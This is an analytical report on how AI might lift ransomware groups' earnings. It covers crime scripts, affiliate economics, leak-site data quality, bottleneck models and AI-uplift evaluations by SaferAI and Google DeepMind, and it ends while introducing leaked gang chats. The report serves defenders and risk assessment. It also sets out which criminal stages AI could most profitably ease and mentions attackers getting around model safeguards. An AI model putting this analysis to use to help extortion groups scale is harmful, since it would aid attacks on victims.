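# Where AI Could Help Ransomware Groups: Finding the Stages That Limit Organized Cybercrime

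## How ransomware groups operate

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The word also refers to the business built on it. Early ransomware spread automatically to many victims, and attackers demanded little from each. According to *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026), attackers then turned to companies and public bodies, which can pay far more, and began to work by hand, one network at a time. In a well-known 2021 case, attackers hit Colonial Pipeline, whose line carries 45% of the fuel for the US East Coast. The line shut down, and the attackers received $4.4 million (Phipps and Nurse, *Inside ransomware groups*, 2026).

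An attack like that usually passes through several hands, and the people involved may know each other only by nickname.

### One attack, from purchase to payout

What follows is fiction, put together from steps that researchers have documented. The victim makes refrigerators for shops and employs about 200 people.

The first criminal in the story is an initial access broker, someone who sells entry to already compromised networks and has no plan to extort anybody. This broker has a working login to the manufacturer's systems, advertises it on a criminal forum, sells it for a flat fee and moves on. The trade is thriving and brokers are advertising more, according to eucrim's *IOCTA 2025*, a summary of Europol's assessment of online crime. A broker can sell the same login more than once, and Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) lists resold logins among the reasons why two unrelated groups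 sometimes attack the same company.

The buyer of the login is an affiliate, an outside attacker who breaks into victims using a ransomware service and keeps most of the ransom. The affiliate spends some days moving from that single login to the company's important machines and copying contracts, payroll files and customer records before encrypting the company's systems.

The affiliate gets the software that does this from a core team that runs ransomware-as-a-service, supplying software and a brand to outside attackers for a share of each ransom. The affiliate logs in to the team's control panel and orders a copy made for this victim. A core team can be very small. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), an analysis of leaked chats from one of the year's busiest services, identifies one apparent administrator who looked after the panel, the software, the servers and the affiliates. That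 person worked with attackers who did the break-ins, people who found ways in, and a few who worked on tools.

On Monday morning the manufacturer's staff find their files locked and a note telling them how to contact the attackers. A company with good backups can restore its files without buying the key, so in the note the attackers also threaten to publish data they copied before encrypting the files. This is called double extortion. Groups publish stolen data on a leak site, a page on the dark web where they name their victims, often with a deadline for payment. Groups began to run these sites in 2019, and most now have one.

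After a week of messages, the two sides settle on $400,000. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that this was the median payment in the third quarter of 2026 among the incidents it worked on. Under the terms in KELA's leaked chats, the affiliate keeps 90%, or $360,000, and the core team gets $40,000. The broker gets nothing beyond the original fee.

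Phipps and Nurse compared the terms that three of the most prominent gangs of recent years offered their affiliates. LockBit took a 20% commission, which would be $80,000 here. BlackCat left its affiliates up to 90%, and Conti paid them a set wage instead of a share. LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom and then pay the gang, while BlackCat collected it and paid the affiliate. In either case, whoever is paid second has to trust the other to hand over their share. After Change Healthcare, a US health-payments company, paid BlackCat, the affiliate behind the break-in allegedly never received a share. Weeks later, the same data reportedly turned up with a rival group, which could then demand money for it again.

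The refrigerator maker paid, but nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment, according to Coveware. When a victim refuses, the affiliate and the core team earn nothing, but the broker keeps the fee.

Some groups now skip encryption and rely only on the threat to publish stolen data. Coveware regards encrypting a whole network as the costly, labour-intensive part of an attack, and its analysts found confirmation in one group's leaked chats that the members had largely stopped doing it. People still loosely call these attacks ransomware. These groups need a core team's software much less, though they may still want a known brand and a leak site.

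### Why narrow skills are enough

No one in the invented attack needed all the skills it required. The broker never spoke to the victim. The affiliate needed to know how to move around a company's network, but not how to write software that encrypts thousands of files and reliably unlocks them again. The core team could have done its part without breaking into anything. Phipps and Nurse note that affiliates do not need the expertise to build their own ransomware because they can use existing ransomware.

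Entry can be cheap, too. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of a database leaked from that gang, describes records of $777 invitations to a low-tier affiliate programme, which the gang used to scout for recruits. But BlackCat interviewed applicants before letting them into its control panel and removed affiliates who earned too little. Joining Conti took interviews and possibly a recommendation from another criminal. Accounts of LockBit's main programme conflict. In some of the sources that Phipps and Nurse reviewed, money was the chief requirement, while in others candidates had to prove past experience and then bring in a minimum amount each month to stay.

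Specialisation lets people with narrow skills take part, but someone still has to have each skill, and much of the work is still manual. Müller and Yannikos gathered 27,629 leak-site posts from 325 groups and found about 49% fewer posts on weekend days than on weekdays. The people behind the posts may keep something like a normal working week, or they may post when victims are at their desks, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

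The 15 most active groups account for more than half of these posts, and the 190 least active for less than 5%. Starting a ransomware brand seems to be much easier than making it grow, which suggests that something other than the software and the website is scarce.

### How many victims there are

KELA counted 3,349 publicly claimed victims from 1 January to 13 May 2026, about 14.5% more than in the same period of 2025. The security company Check Point, which keeps its own count, found 2,122 victims on leak sites in the first quarter and 2,139 in the second, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). Its third-quarter total rose to 2,830, the highest on record, as Pogorelec reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Those claims came from 117 brands, 42 of which had made no known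 claims before.

All of these figures count what criminals chose to post. The refrigerator maker would appear in none of them because it paid before the deadline, partly to keep its name off the site. Such payments don't always work, since the leaked chats that Coveware discusses exposed several victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet.

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) compared three lists of victims in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022: police reports, the cases of one large incident-response company (which helps victims recover) and leak sites. The researchers matched names across the lists and used the overlaps to estimate how many victims were on none of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If a second catch contains half of the animals tagged in the first, it has probably taken about half of the population.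 The simple version of this method assumes that a victim on one list is no more or less likely to be on another. The third list let the researchers relax that assumption.

There were an estimated 356 attacks on companies with more than 50 employees. Based on matched cases, about 40 of them, or one in nine, appeared on leak sites. The margins of error are wide, the figures stop at 2022, and the estimate for small companies was too unstable to use. Small companies probably appear on leak sites even less often, since a group that wants to look formidable gains little by naming them.

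A leak site can omit most of a gang's victims. According to Curated Intelligence's *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022), the Avaddon gang handed over 2,934 decryption keys, reportedly one per victim, when it shut down in June 2021. It had published data from only 182 victims, about 6% of the total. The others did not necessarily all pay, since the gang may never have stolen data from some of them.

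Leak-site counts can also overstate the number of victims, because groups lie. In early 2026 a new group called 0APT listed 549 victims within a few weeks. A rival then broke into its servers and published the logs, which showed that 0APT had been running its site from a mobile phone and that the supposedly stolen data it offered for download was random noise. Bitdefender counted 3,014 claimed victims in the first quarter of 2026, about 15% more than a year earlier, but excluding 0APT reduced the total to 2,465, about 6% fewer than a year earlier.

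KELA does not state whether its total of 3,349 includes these false claims, and the evidence is mixed. Its growth rate is close to Bitdefender's uncorrected one, but its total averages about 25 claims a day, which is closer to Bitdefender's corrected rate of 27 than to the uncorrected 33. If KELA's total does include the false claims, removing them would turn its 14.5% rise into a fall of around 4%.

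Duplicate and old claims also make the counts less reliable. Bitdefender found 49 organisations that two different groups had each claimed, sometimes because of two separate break-ins and sometimes because one theft had been advertised twice. The record third-quarter count includes a batch that one group posted in July, apparently made up of older cases. Trackers also disagree. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks that quarter. Check Point counted about 200 more. Both called the quarter a record, so the rise is probably not just a result of how one tracker counts.

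Even if leak sites were accurate, they would be a poor measure of attackers' output, because groups post the victims who refuse to pay. Payment rates are near their historic lows, and when more victims refuse, the lists grow even if the number of attacks does not. A 15% year-on-year rise in claimed victims is therefore weak evidence that ransomware groups have become more productive, with or without AI.

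Even better counts would not show what limits the business. If AI let the core team in the invented attack write its software in half the time, the affiliate would still need to buy a login and spend days inside the network, and the company would still have a four-in-five chance of refusing to pay. AI would add little by helping with a job that already has enough capable people, but helping with one that is short of them could let the whole chain earn more. The question is therefore which job limits the business and whether AI makes that job easier.

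## Crime scripts: dividing an offence into stages

Finding the stage that limits a ransomware group first requires a list of all the stages, which criminologists make by writing a crime script. A crime script is a step-by-step account of how people commit a type of offence, including the people, skills and resources each step needs. Derek Cornish, then at the London School of Economics, set out the method in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994).

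### Cornish's method

The term "script" comes from cognitive science, where Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used it in the 1970s for the knowledge that lets people get through a familiar routine or follow a story about one. A common example is a restaurant meal, in which a customer enters, waits for a table, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The routine has scenes, roles, props and a location, and the early scenes make the later ones possible.

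Cornish applied this to crime. *From storytelling to scripting*, a paper on how to write crime scripts, reproduces Cornish's script for burglary, in which the burglar makes two trips. On the first, the burglar drives around a neighbourhood and chooses a house. On the second, the burglar waits nearby, checks whether anyone is home and whether the neighbours could see, then breaks in, collects the goods and leaves. The break-in is one of 18 activities in the script.

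Cornish intended crime scripts for situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular steps of an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. Its practitioners do not try to change offenders' character and need not know who they are. In 1994, they often knew only part of a crime in detail, so they concentrated on a few points, such as the choice of target. A script gives them more places to intervene. It is just as useful for asking where a new technology could help offenders, because it lists steps that analysts might otherwise miss.

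Investigators' work habits can leave gaps in what they know about a crime. A professional car thief has to steal a car, hide it, disguise it and sell it. Cornish suggested that police officers, because their job is detection, may pay more attention to disguised cars than to information that could prevent thefts. Cornish's remedy was a general template that runs from preparation and entry through the main act to the aftermath and the offender's exit. An analyst who fills it in for a particular crime can see which stages still lack information.

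Cornish also warned against grouping crimes together too early. Taking a car for a joyride requires different skills from taking one for export, and a measure that stops joyriders may have no effect on exporters.

Even within one type of crime, offenders may have several ways to complete the same step. *Love as Bait*, a study of online romance scams, calls these alternatives "equifinal actions". In the invented attack on the refrigerator maker, the affiliate bought a login but could have tried to trick an employee into revealing one. If AI improves the trick, the affiliate gains only to the extent that tricking an employee becomes a better option than buying a login.

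Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, found the script concept's foundation in cognitive science unclear, and too narrow for the ways researchers now use it. A restaurant customer knows the script for eating out, but there may be no one who knows the whole script of a ransomware attack. The broker who sold the login, for example, may not have known how the affiliate would launder the ransom. A ransomware script is better understood as an analyst's reconstruction from several sources, a kind of script that Cornish's method also allowed for.

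### Scripts for ransomware

*Ransomware during the corona-era* (2021), De Jong's master's thesis at Leiden University, contains an early script for attacks on healthcare. In *Your files have been encrypted* (2023), Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt found that most research still dealt with technical matters or single stages. They aimed to cover the whole process, including what people do in it, using 44 court documents from Dutch- and English-speaking countries and interviews with 10 experts.

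The groups the researchers studied put time and money into software and infrastructure, outsourced parts of the work and sometimes offered their victims customer service. The researchers also looked for facilitators, the outside conditions and services that make the offence easier. Examples include victims' poor security and mixers, which are services that pool many people's cryptocurrency to obscure its origin.

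Their script covers victims as well as offenders. *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026), a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, cites it as part of the work that has drawn attention to how victims' decisions influence an attack. A burglary script doesn't include victims' decisions because a burglar, unlike a ransomware group, doesn't need the victim to agree to pay.

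In *Ransomware* (2022), Meurs, Junger and colleagues proposed a more detailed script with ten steps. Attackers develop software and infrastructure, or hire them through a ransomware service. They gain access to a network, move through it, steal data and encrypt files. They then communicate with the victim, who decides whether to pay, perhaps after bargaining. Some add further blackmail, such as calls to the victim's customers. Finally, the attackers cash out.

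Few attacks need all ten steps. The criminals behind a strain called eCh0raix encrypt only network storage devices and leave a note with a fixed price. In the Dutch police reports that Meurs and colleagues studied, they demanded €750 on average. Conti used almost every step and demanded an average of €6.6 million. The extra steps don't fully explain the difference, because Conti's victims were also far larger, with average annual revenue of €437 million against €1.3 million for eCh0raix's.

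The researchers started with 453 reports filed between January 2019 and July 2022 and kept 353 attacks on organisations. They used the script to measure how much effort the attackers had made, and found that more effort generally went with larger demands. Data theft, use of a ransomware service and the means of communication all helped to predict the demand. The median demand was about €21,000 when attackers used their own chat site and about €3,500 when they used other channels.

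This tests an idea about effort, and only indirectly tests the script. The researchers had no direct measure of software development, movement inside the network or cashing out. In 65% of the cases they also did not know whether the attackers had stolen data, and in 51% they did not know whether the attackers had used a ransomware service. They filled these gaps with statistical estimates.

Their treatment of ransomware services shows how hard it is to infer effort from a list of steps. They reasoned when describing the script that specialisation should reduce the total work, but when coding the reports they counted the use of a service as a sign of more effort. Both could be true if services save labour on each attack but attract people who attempt more ambitious ones, though the police reports are not enough to establish this.

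The Australian Institute of Criminology published another script study, *Analysing the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups*. It covers groups that attacked organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from 2020 to 2022, and combines crime scripts with existing cybersecurity frameworks. In a companion paper, *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups*, Whelan, Bright and colleagues (2025) drew on leak sites to count 865 attacks. Conti, LockBit and Pysa together carried out 37% of them.

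A list of stages can still apply after the groups it came from have disappeared. The median group was active for only 1.36 years. This probably understates how long criminal careers last, since the data stop after three years, some groups changed their names, and three versions of LockBit appear as separate groups. But brands do disappear quickly. Pysa stopped in late 2021 and Conti in mid-2022, but their successors still have to get into networks, pressure victims and collect the money.

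### How technical attack models differ

Security specialists have step-by-step models of their own, which describe the intrusion in much more detail. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal, so that defenders can check which ones they would notice or stop. One entry, *Data Encrypted for Impact*, covers the encryption of a victim's files, including the kinds of files attackers usually choose. It lists ransom as one possible motive and making the data permanently inaccessible as another.

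*Lifecycle of a Ransomware Incident*, a chart from New Zealand's computer emergency response team (CERT NZ), divides an attack into three phases. The attacker looks for a way into the network, tries to gain access to all its devices, and then steals and encrypts data and demands a ransom. The chart ends with the ransom demand, and at that point in the attack on the refrigerator maker, the broker was the only criminal who had earned anything.

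ATT&CK covers some preparation, such as obtaining servers or buying access, but it has no stages for hiring and supervising people, negotiating a price or turning cryptocurrency into money that criminals can safely spend. These omissions make sense for a company's security team, which can do little about how a gang runs its business. But they would mislead anyone trying to judge how much AI adds to that business, because an AI system could carry out every technique in the catalogue and still leave its user without affiliates, a payment or a way to spend the money.

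A script has the opposite weakness of giving too little detail about the intrusion. The script by Meurs and colleagues treats "lateral movement", the usual term for going from one machine to others in the same network, as a single step, though it can take an affiliate days and involve many different techniques. Combining the two kinds of model, as the Australian study did, keeps the detail of the intrusion and also covers the work around it.

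### What scripts cannot show

A crime script lists the steps an attack needs, but it doesn't show which steps only a few people can carry out. For example, a ransomware script would include writing the encryption software whether ten or ten thousand people could do it.

Court files also over-represent offenders who made mistakes or lived within reach of a cooperative police force, because they cover only people whom the police identified and prosecutors charged. If the best launderers are rarely caught, a script drawn from court files will make laundering look clumsier than it is. Because prosecutions are slow, a file may also describe methods that criminals have since dropped. Expert interviews can correct some of these biases, but many experts learn about ransomware from the same investigations.

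Police reports depend on victims coming forward, and most do not. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Falling victim to ransomware* summarises a 2025 study in which Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt surveyed Dutch freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized businesses. About 92% of those who had never suffered a ransomware attack said they would contact the police, but only about 18% of the 189 victims had done so. Some of the others had solved the problem themselves or with other help, and some believed the police would do nothing. Meurs and colleagues suspect that victims who pay are less willing to report, so the 21% who had paid in their data may be too low a figure for victims in general.

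Victims who do report often know little about what the attackers did. In the same Dutch data, the time of the first malicious activity is missing in 75% of cases, and the time of the data theft in 92%. Victims' reports are most informative about what they could see, such as the ransom note, the demand and the state of the backups. They contain little about how long an affiliate worked in the network, and less about how a gang hires people or divides its income.

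### Six stages of a ransomware business

The table condenses the published scripts for organised groups that attack companies into six stages and shows where the ten steps of Meurs and colleagues fit. The last column mainly follows the division of labour that Whelan and colleagues describe, though the division varies between services.

| Stage | Work involved | Steps in the script by Meurs and colleagues | Who usually does it |
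|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into victims' networks | Finding or buying a way in | Access | Affiliates and initial access brokers |
| Working inside a network | Reaching important machines, copying data, encrypting files | Lateral movement, data exfiltration, encryption | Affiliates |
| Writing and maintaining the software | Building the ransomware and the systems behind it, and keeping them running | Development | Core team |
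| Negotiating and making use of stolen data | Setting a price, bargaining, threatening to publish | Communication, payment, blackmail | Affiliates, with the core team running the leak site |
| Collecting and laundering the ransom | Receiving cryptocurrency and making it safe to spend | Cash-out | Core team or affiliates, depending on the service |
| Recruiting, managing and trusting staff | Finding capable people, paying them and preventing cheating | Ransomware-as-a-service, in part | Core team |

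The largest addition is staffing, which the script by Meurs and colleagues includes only as collaboration with a ransomware service or another group. But even a technically successful attack can go wrong if partners cheat each other, as allegedly happened after the Change Healthcare break-in.

Cornish's warning about lumping crimes together also applies to these six stages. Groups that steal data without encrypting it need little from the software stage, and attackers who charge every victim the same €750 have almost nothing to negotiate. AI could therefore matter a great deal to one kind of extortion and hardly at all to another, even if both are recorded as ransomware.

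Some stages also repeat more often than others. Affiliates have to get into each new victim's network and work inside it, and someone has to bargain with each victim who replies. A core team can write its software once and supply it to every affiliate, updating it when something breaks or defenders learn to counter it. An AI tool that saves a day of work inside a network can therefore save that day on every attack, while one that saves a day of writing the original software saves it only once.

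## What counts as a bottleneck, and what counts as uplift

A stage of a ransomware operation is a bottleneck if its limited capacity sets how much the whole operation can earn. The test for each stage is whether the group would earn more if that stage became easier and nothing else changed.

"Earning more" here means taking in more ransom money. Making any stage cheaper saves the group money, but it brings in more ransoms only if the group can spend the savings on the bottleneck.

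Many necessary steps are not bottlenecks. Every attack needs a ransom note, but writing one takes minutes, and a group that wrote them twice as fast would earn the same. Difficult steps are not always bottlenecks either. Writing reliable ransomware is hard, but once a core team has done it, supplying it to one more affiliate takes almost no extra work.

A choke point is a stage where defenders or police can disrupt an operation with little effort. Analysts can find one by asking what would happen if the stage became harder, rather than easier. If all of a service's affiliates log in to one control panel, police who seize it can interrupt every attack in progress. A second panel would not increase the group's income, so the panel is a choke point but not a bottleneck.

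### An example with numbers

Suppose a core team and its affiliates have the monthly capacities below. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Attacks the group can handle in a month |
|---|---|
| Getting into victims' networks | 40 |
| Working inside a network | 10 |
| Writing and maintaining the software | 200 |
| Negotiating and making use of stolen data | 25 |
| Collecting and laundering the ransom | 15 |
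| Recruiting, managing and trusting staff | 30 |

The laundering figure converts ransoms into attacks. The group's launderer can handle three ransoms a month, and if one victim in five pays, it takes 15 attacks to produce three ransoms.

Every attack has to pass through every stage, so the smallest capacity sets the output:

output = min(40, 10, 200, 25, 15, 30) = 10 attacks a month

Two of those ten victims each pay $400,000, the same price as in the invented attack on the refrigerator maker, so the group takes in $800,000 a month.

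If an AI tool doubles the group's software capacity to 400, the group still completes 10 attacks and takes in $800,000. Doubling the supply of networks to enter has no effect either, because the affiliates already have more logins than they can use.

Doubling the capacity for work inside networks, from 10 to 20, raises output only to 15 attacks, because the launderer cannot take a fourth ransom. Income grows by half, to $1.2 million. Even an AI agent (a language model that issues actions, reads the results and decides what to do next) that could work inside any number of networks at once would not get the group past 15 attacks. To go beyond that, the group would need more laundering capacity, and then it would run into the next limit.

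### Where the simple model fails

Real groups can replace one kind of work with another. If 30 of the 40 networks in the table come from bought logins and 10 from tricking employees, the two capacities add up, so a shortage of one matters less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the organisation SaferAI, includes this kind of substitution in its models of attacks. It distinguishes techniques that an attacker must complete together from techniques where one success is enough, and for the second kind it records whether the attacker can try all the options or must pick one.

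Groups can also substitute across stages. A group that cannot get reliable encryption software can steal data and skip encryption, as some groups now do. Staff can also move between stages. If AI saves the core team's programmers half their week, and they can spend that time working inside victims' networks, easing a stage with spare capacity does raise output. The condition that nothing else changes excludes this reassignment, though a sensible gang leader would try it.

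The capacity model also assumes all attacks are alike, but their quality varies. Suppose AI makes the group's negotiators more persuasive, so that one victim in four pays instead of one in five. The same ten attacks a month would then bring in an average of 2.5 ransoms, or $1 million, even though the negotiators were never short of time.

Murray and colleagues start from success rates instead of capacities. They estimate annual harm from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds. If there are five steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of attempts succeed. Raising one step to 90% increases that to about 37%, whichever step it is.

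In the success-rate model, no single step is the bottleneck, but some have much more room for improvement than others. Perfecting a step that already works 95% of the time multiplies the overall success rate by about 1.05, while perfecting one that works 20% of the time multiplies it by five. Ransomware groups face both failed attempts and a shortage of staff time. The capacity model fits best where work is piling up before a stage, and the success-rate model fits best where people have time to try but often fail.

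The test covers one group, but AI could also enable outsiders to start new ones. Ransomware as a whole could then earn more even if no existing group did, depending on whether the newcomers bring more of whatever is scarce. If ten new groups all needed the same few launderers, they would mostly divide the existing income among more people.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI over what the same attacker could achieve without it. The baseline includes the ready-made programs, guides and specialists for hire that existed before language models. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, points out that outsourcing already lowers the barriers for aspiring criminals.

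If an AI system writes working ransomware for someone who cannot program, the uplift looks enormous compared with that person working alone, because they could previously do nothing. But they could also have joined a ransomware service, which in KELA's leaked chats cost 10% of each ransom. Using their own software instead would raise their take by only about 11%, and they would lose the service's brand and leak site.

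Some evidence suggests that ready-made tools matter to the comparison. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that people with little skill got little out of AI coding tools compared with pre-made scripts, and that most of the benefit went to people who could already program. The study covers the online underground but not serious organised crime, so it is only indirect evidence about established ransomware groups.

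The right baseline also depends on the question. Murray and colleagues compared AI-assisted attackers with attackers who make negligible use of AI, which suits an estimate of AI's total effect. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what that model would add for criminals who already have older ones, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, so their estimates describe what AI could add if safeguards did nothing.

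Murray and colleagues name three forms of uplift. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims. To look for target uplift, they modelled the same type of ransomware attack twice, once against small companies and once against large ones.

The difference matters for the group in the table. If AI only helps the group get into more networks, the group gains nothing, because it already has logins it hasn't used. If AI makes its affiliates fail less often once they are inside, they complete more attacks in the same number of hours. If AI lets them take on victims who pay twice as much, income can double without any more attacks. Targeting higher-paying victims is therefore a way around a limit on the number of attacks, though perhaps not a complete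 one. Large networks probably take longer to work through, and a launderer may be limited by the amount of money as well as the number of ransoms.

### Stolen passwords and spam

Two studies of older cybercrimes looked for the limiting stage before people were asking about AI. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examined theft from American consumers' bank accounts. US banks reimburse customers for fraudulent transfers, so they have a strong incentive to make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. This undercuts the common assumption that a criminal with a stolen password could empty an account.

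Thieves therefore relied on money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank cannot reverse. Many mules believed they had a real job working from home. When the bank reversed the original transfer, the mule bore the loss.

Stolen bank logins were plentiful. Researchers found 8,310 in ten days on one network of infected computers, or about 303,000 a year. A journalist who interviewed more than 150 money mules reported that most handled only one transfer. If each mule handled one, using every login from this network would have taken around 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 times more stolen logins than the available mules could process.

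Prices also suggested that emptying accounts was the hard part. Sellers offered bank logins for at most about 5% of the money in the account, and Florêncio and Herley reasoned that nobody would give up the other 95% if emptying accounts were easy. They compared the stolen logins to a lake and the mules to a narrow pipe that drains it, so reducing the number of logins stolen might not reduce the harm at all. By the same reasoning, a tool that stole passwords faster would have done little for the thieves.

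If affiliates keep 90% of a ransom and the core team gets 10%, the split may partly reflect that people who can carry out attacks are scarcer than the software they use. But part of the affiliates' share also covers their costs, since they pay for logins and do most of the work on each victim.

Florêncio and Herley's evidence was indirect too. Their prices were asking prices, and the researchers knew of no published account of anyone watching a sale go through. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), they had concluded that mule recruitment appeared to be the true bottleneck. A year later they called it a good candidate, alongside the banks' fraud detection, and limited their conclusions to US consumer accounts.

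In the other study, *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the email to the product. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and bought more than 100 items from the advertised shops, which sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then traced who provided each shop's web address, hosting, card payments and deliveries. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

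Other parts of the business were concentrated as well. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another, sometimes for under a dollar. A new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks were willing to provide one. The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many sellers switched banks during that time, but only one bank appeared from outside the original set.

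Levchenko and colleagues called payment a bottleneck because sellers had few alternative banks and switching was hard. In this report's terms, that is a choke point. Their data show that losing a bank would hurt the sellers, but not that the banks were limiting sales. If three banks could already process every order, adding a fourth would not have increased sales.

Password thieves and spammers both depended on a stage close to getting paid, but the two findings have different implications for AI. More mules would probably have made password thieves richer, so a technology that recruited mules would have been dangerous. The spam study instead identifies a good place for defenders to act, and the researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved.

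### How cybercrimes grow

A stage that stops newcomers from starting may be different from the one that stops an established group from growing. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by treating cybercrime as entrepreneurship. Its model has six elements. A new kind of crime needs preconditions, such as a way for strangers to pay each other online. Criminals who overcome the barriers to entry then look for pathways to scale, which bottlenecks can obstruct. Defenders and competing criminals may also interfere. Finally, saturation limits growth, for instance when too many criminals chase the same victims.

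The affiliate system helped ransomware groups grow because a core team could add attackers without hiring and training each one. The leak-site data already suggest that starting a brand is much easier than growing it. AI could make starting one even easier and produce many more small groups without removing whatever keeps them small.

The gains from a new tool can shrink as more criminals adopt it. Florêncio and Herley argued that password theft kept attracting thieves for as long as it was profitable, which reduced the average thief's share. The total also shrank because banks and browser makers responded to the thefts. If every ransomware group gets the same AI tool, each group could lose part of its advantage in this way.

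Criminals also have trouble paying for growth. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers observe that a criminal gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to fund new products from its profits. This may make cheap AI tools attractive to a small group that could not afford to hire a specialist.

Hughes and colleagues applied the growth model to AI. They consider coding a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, and argue that a key barrier to scale for many criminal businesses is automating "boring" work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. If that also holds for ransomware groups, an AI system that managed affiliates and kept accounts might add more than one that wrote malicious software. This still needs to be tested, and a forum where people sell small-scale services is not the best place to do it.

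### Google DeepMind's definition

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the word "bottleneck" in a more technical setting in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They wanted to know which tests of an AI model's hacking skills are informative about real attacks. They argue that complex attacks have been out of most people's reach because some stages have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise. The main danger, in their view, is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money and expertise those stages require.

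"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks and identifies seven common types of attack. It identifies the bottlenecks in each type and selects tests that cover the skills involved. It proposes measuring how far AI reduces time, failures and the expertise required, compared with people using tools without AI. It distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of 50 challenges. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still relevant.

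To check their choice of bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The experts estimated the days of work and other expenses for each phase of an attack, and the researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000. Any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost counted as a bottleneck.

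Weaponisation, which includes preparing the malicious software, was the most common bottleneck. It passed the threshold in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, passed it in seven and averaged about 19%.

This definition matches the earnings test only if the group can move its resources freely between stages. Suppose a group has a fixed budget and can spend it on any kind of work. If AI halves the cost of a stage that takes 36% of the budget, each attack becomes 18% cheaper, and the same budget pays for about 22% more attacks. Halving the cost of a stage that takes 3% pays for less than 2% more, so the expensive stages matter most for a group like this.

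Using a single salary builds that condition into the survey, because it treats a day of one kind of work as interchangeable with a day of any other. But a ransomware group may lack something it cannot easily buy, such as a launderer it trusts. Laundering could take a small share of the group's spending and still cap its income, as it nearly does in the invented example.

Cost shares can also exaggerate the importance of work that a group does only once. The experts priced each attack as if someone had to prepare it from scratch. If ransomware costs $200,000 to write and affiliates use it in 100 attacks, the development cost is $2,000 per attack, or half a percent of a $400,000 ransom.

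The choice of attacks also makes the result harder to apply to ransomware groups. The 13 cases include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Only one, the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, closely resembles the business described here. Like ATT&CK, the survey's phases leave out negotiating ransoms, laundering money and managing staff.

In their general description, Rodriguez and colleagues call a bottleneck a stage with significant hurdles that gives defenders a better opportunity to disrupt the attack. This is closer to a difficult choke point than to a stage that limits the group. Defenders can reasonably look for such stages, and high costs are a good first clue to where AI might help attackers. But showing that a stage limits a ransomware group would require signs of scarcity inside the business, such as logins that nobody has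 time to use, victims waiting for a reply, or a gang that keeps raising its offer for the same kind of specialist.

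## Leaked gang communications as evidence

A ransomware group that is short of logins, coders or money launderers will probably discuss the problem in its own chats. Outsiders rarely see those chats, but since 2022 leakers have published internal records from four major groups: Conti, Black Basta, LockBit and The Gentlemen.

### The four leaks

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Conti's leaders declared their support for the Russian government. Two days later, a new Twitter account, @ContiLeaks, began posting links to the gang's internal files. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) attributes the leak to a Ukrainian security researcher. The files included source code and the logs of two chat systems, Jabber and Rocket.Chat. Staff used Jabber to ask managers for pay and expenses. The teams that worked on getting into networks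 were among the users of Rocket.Chat.

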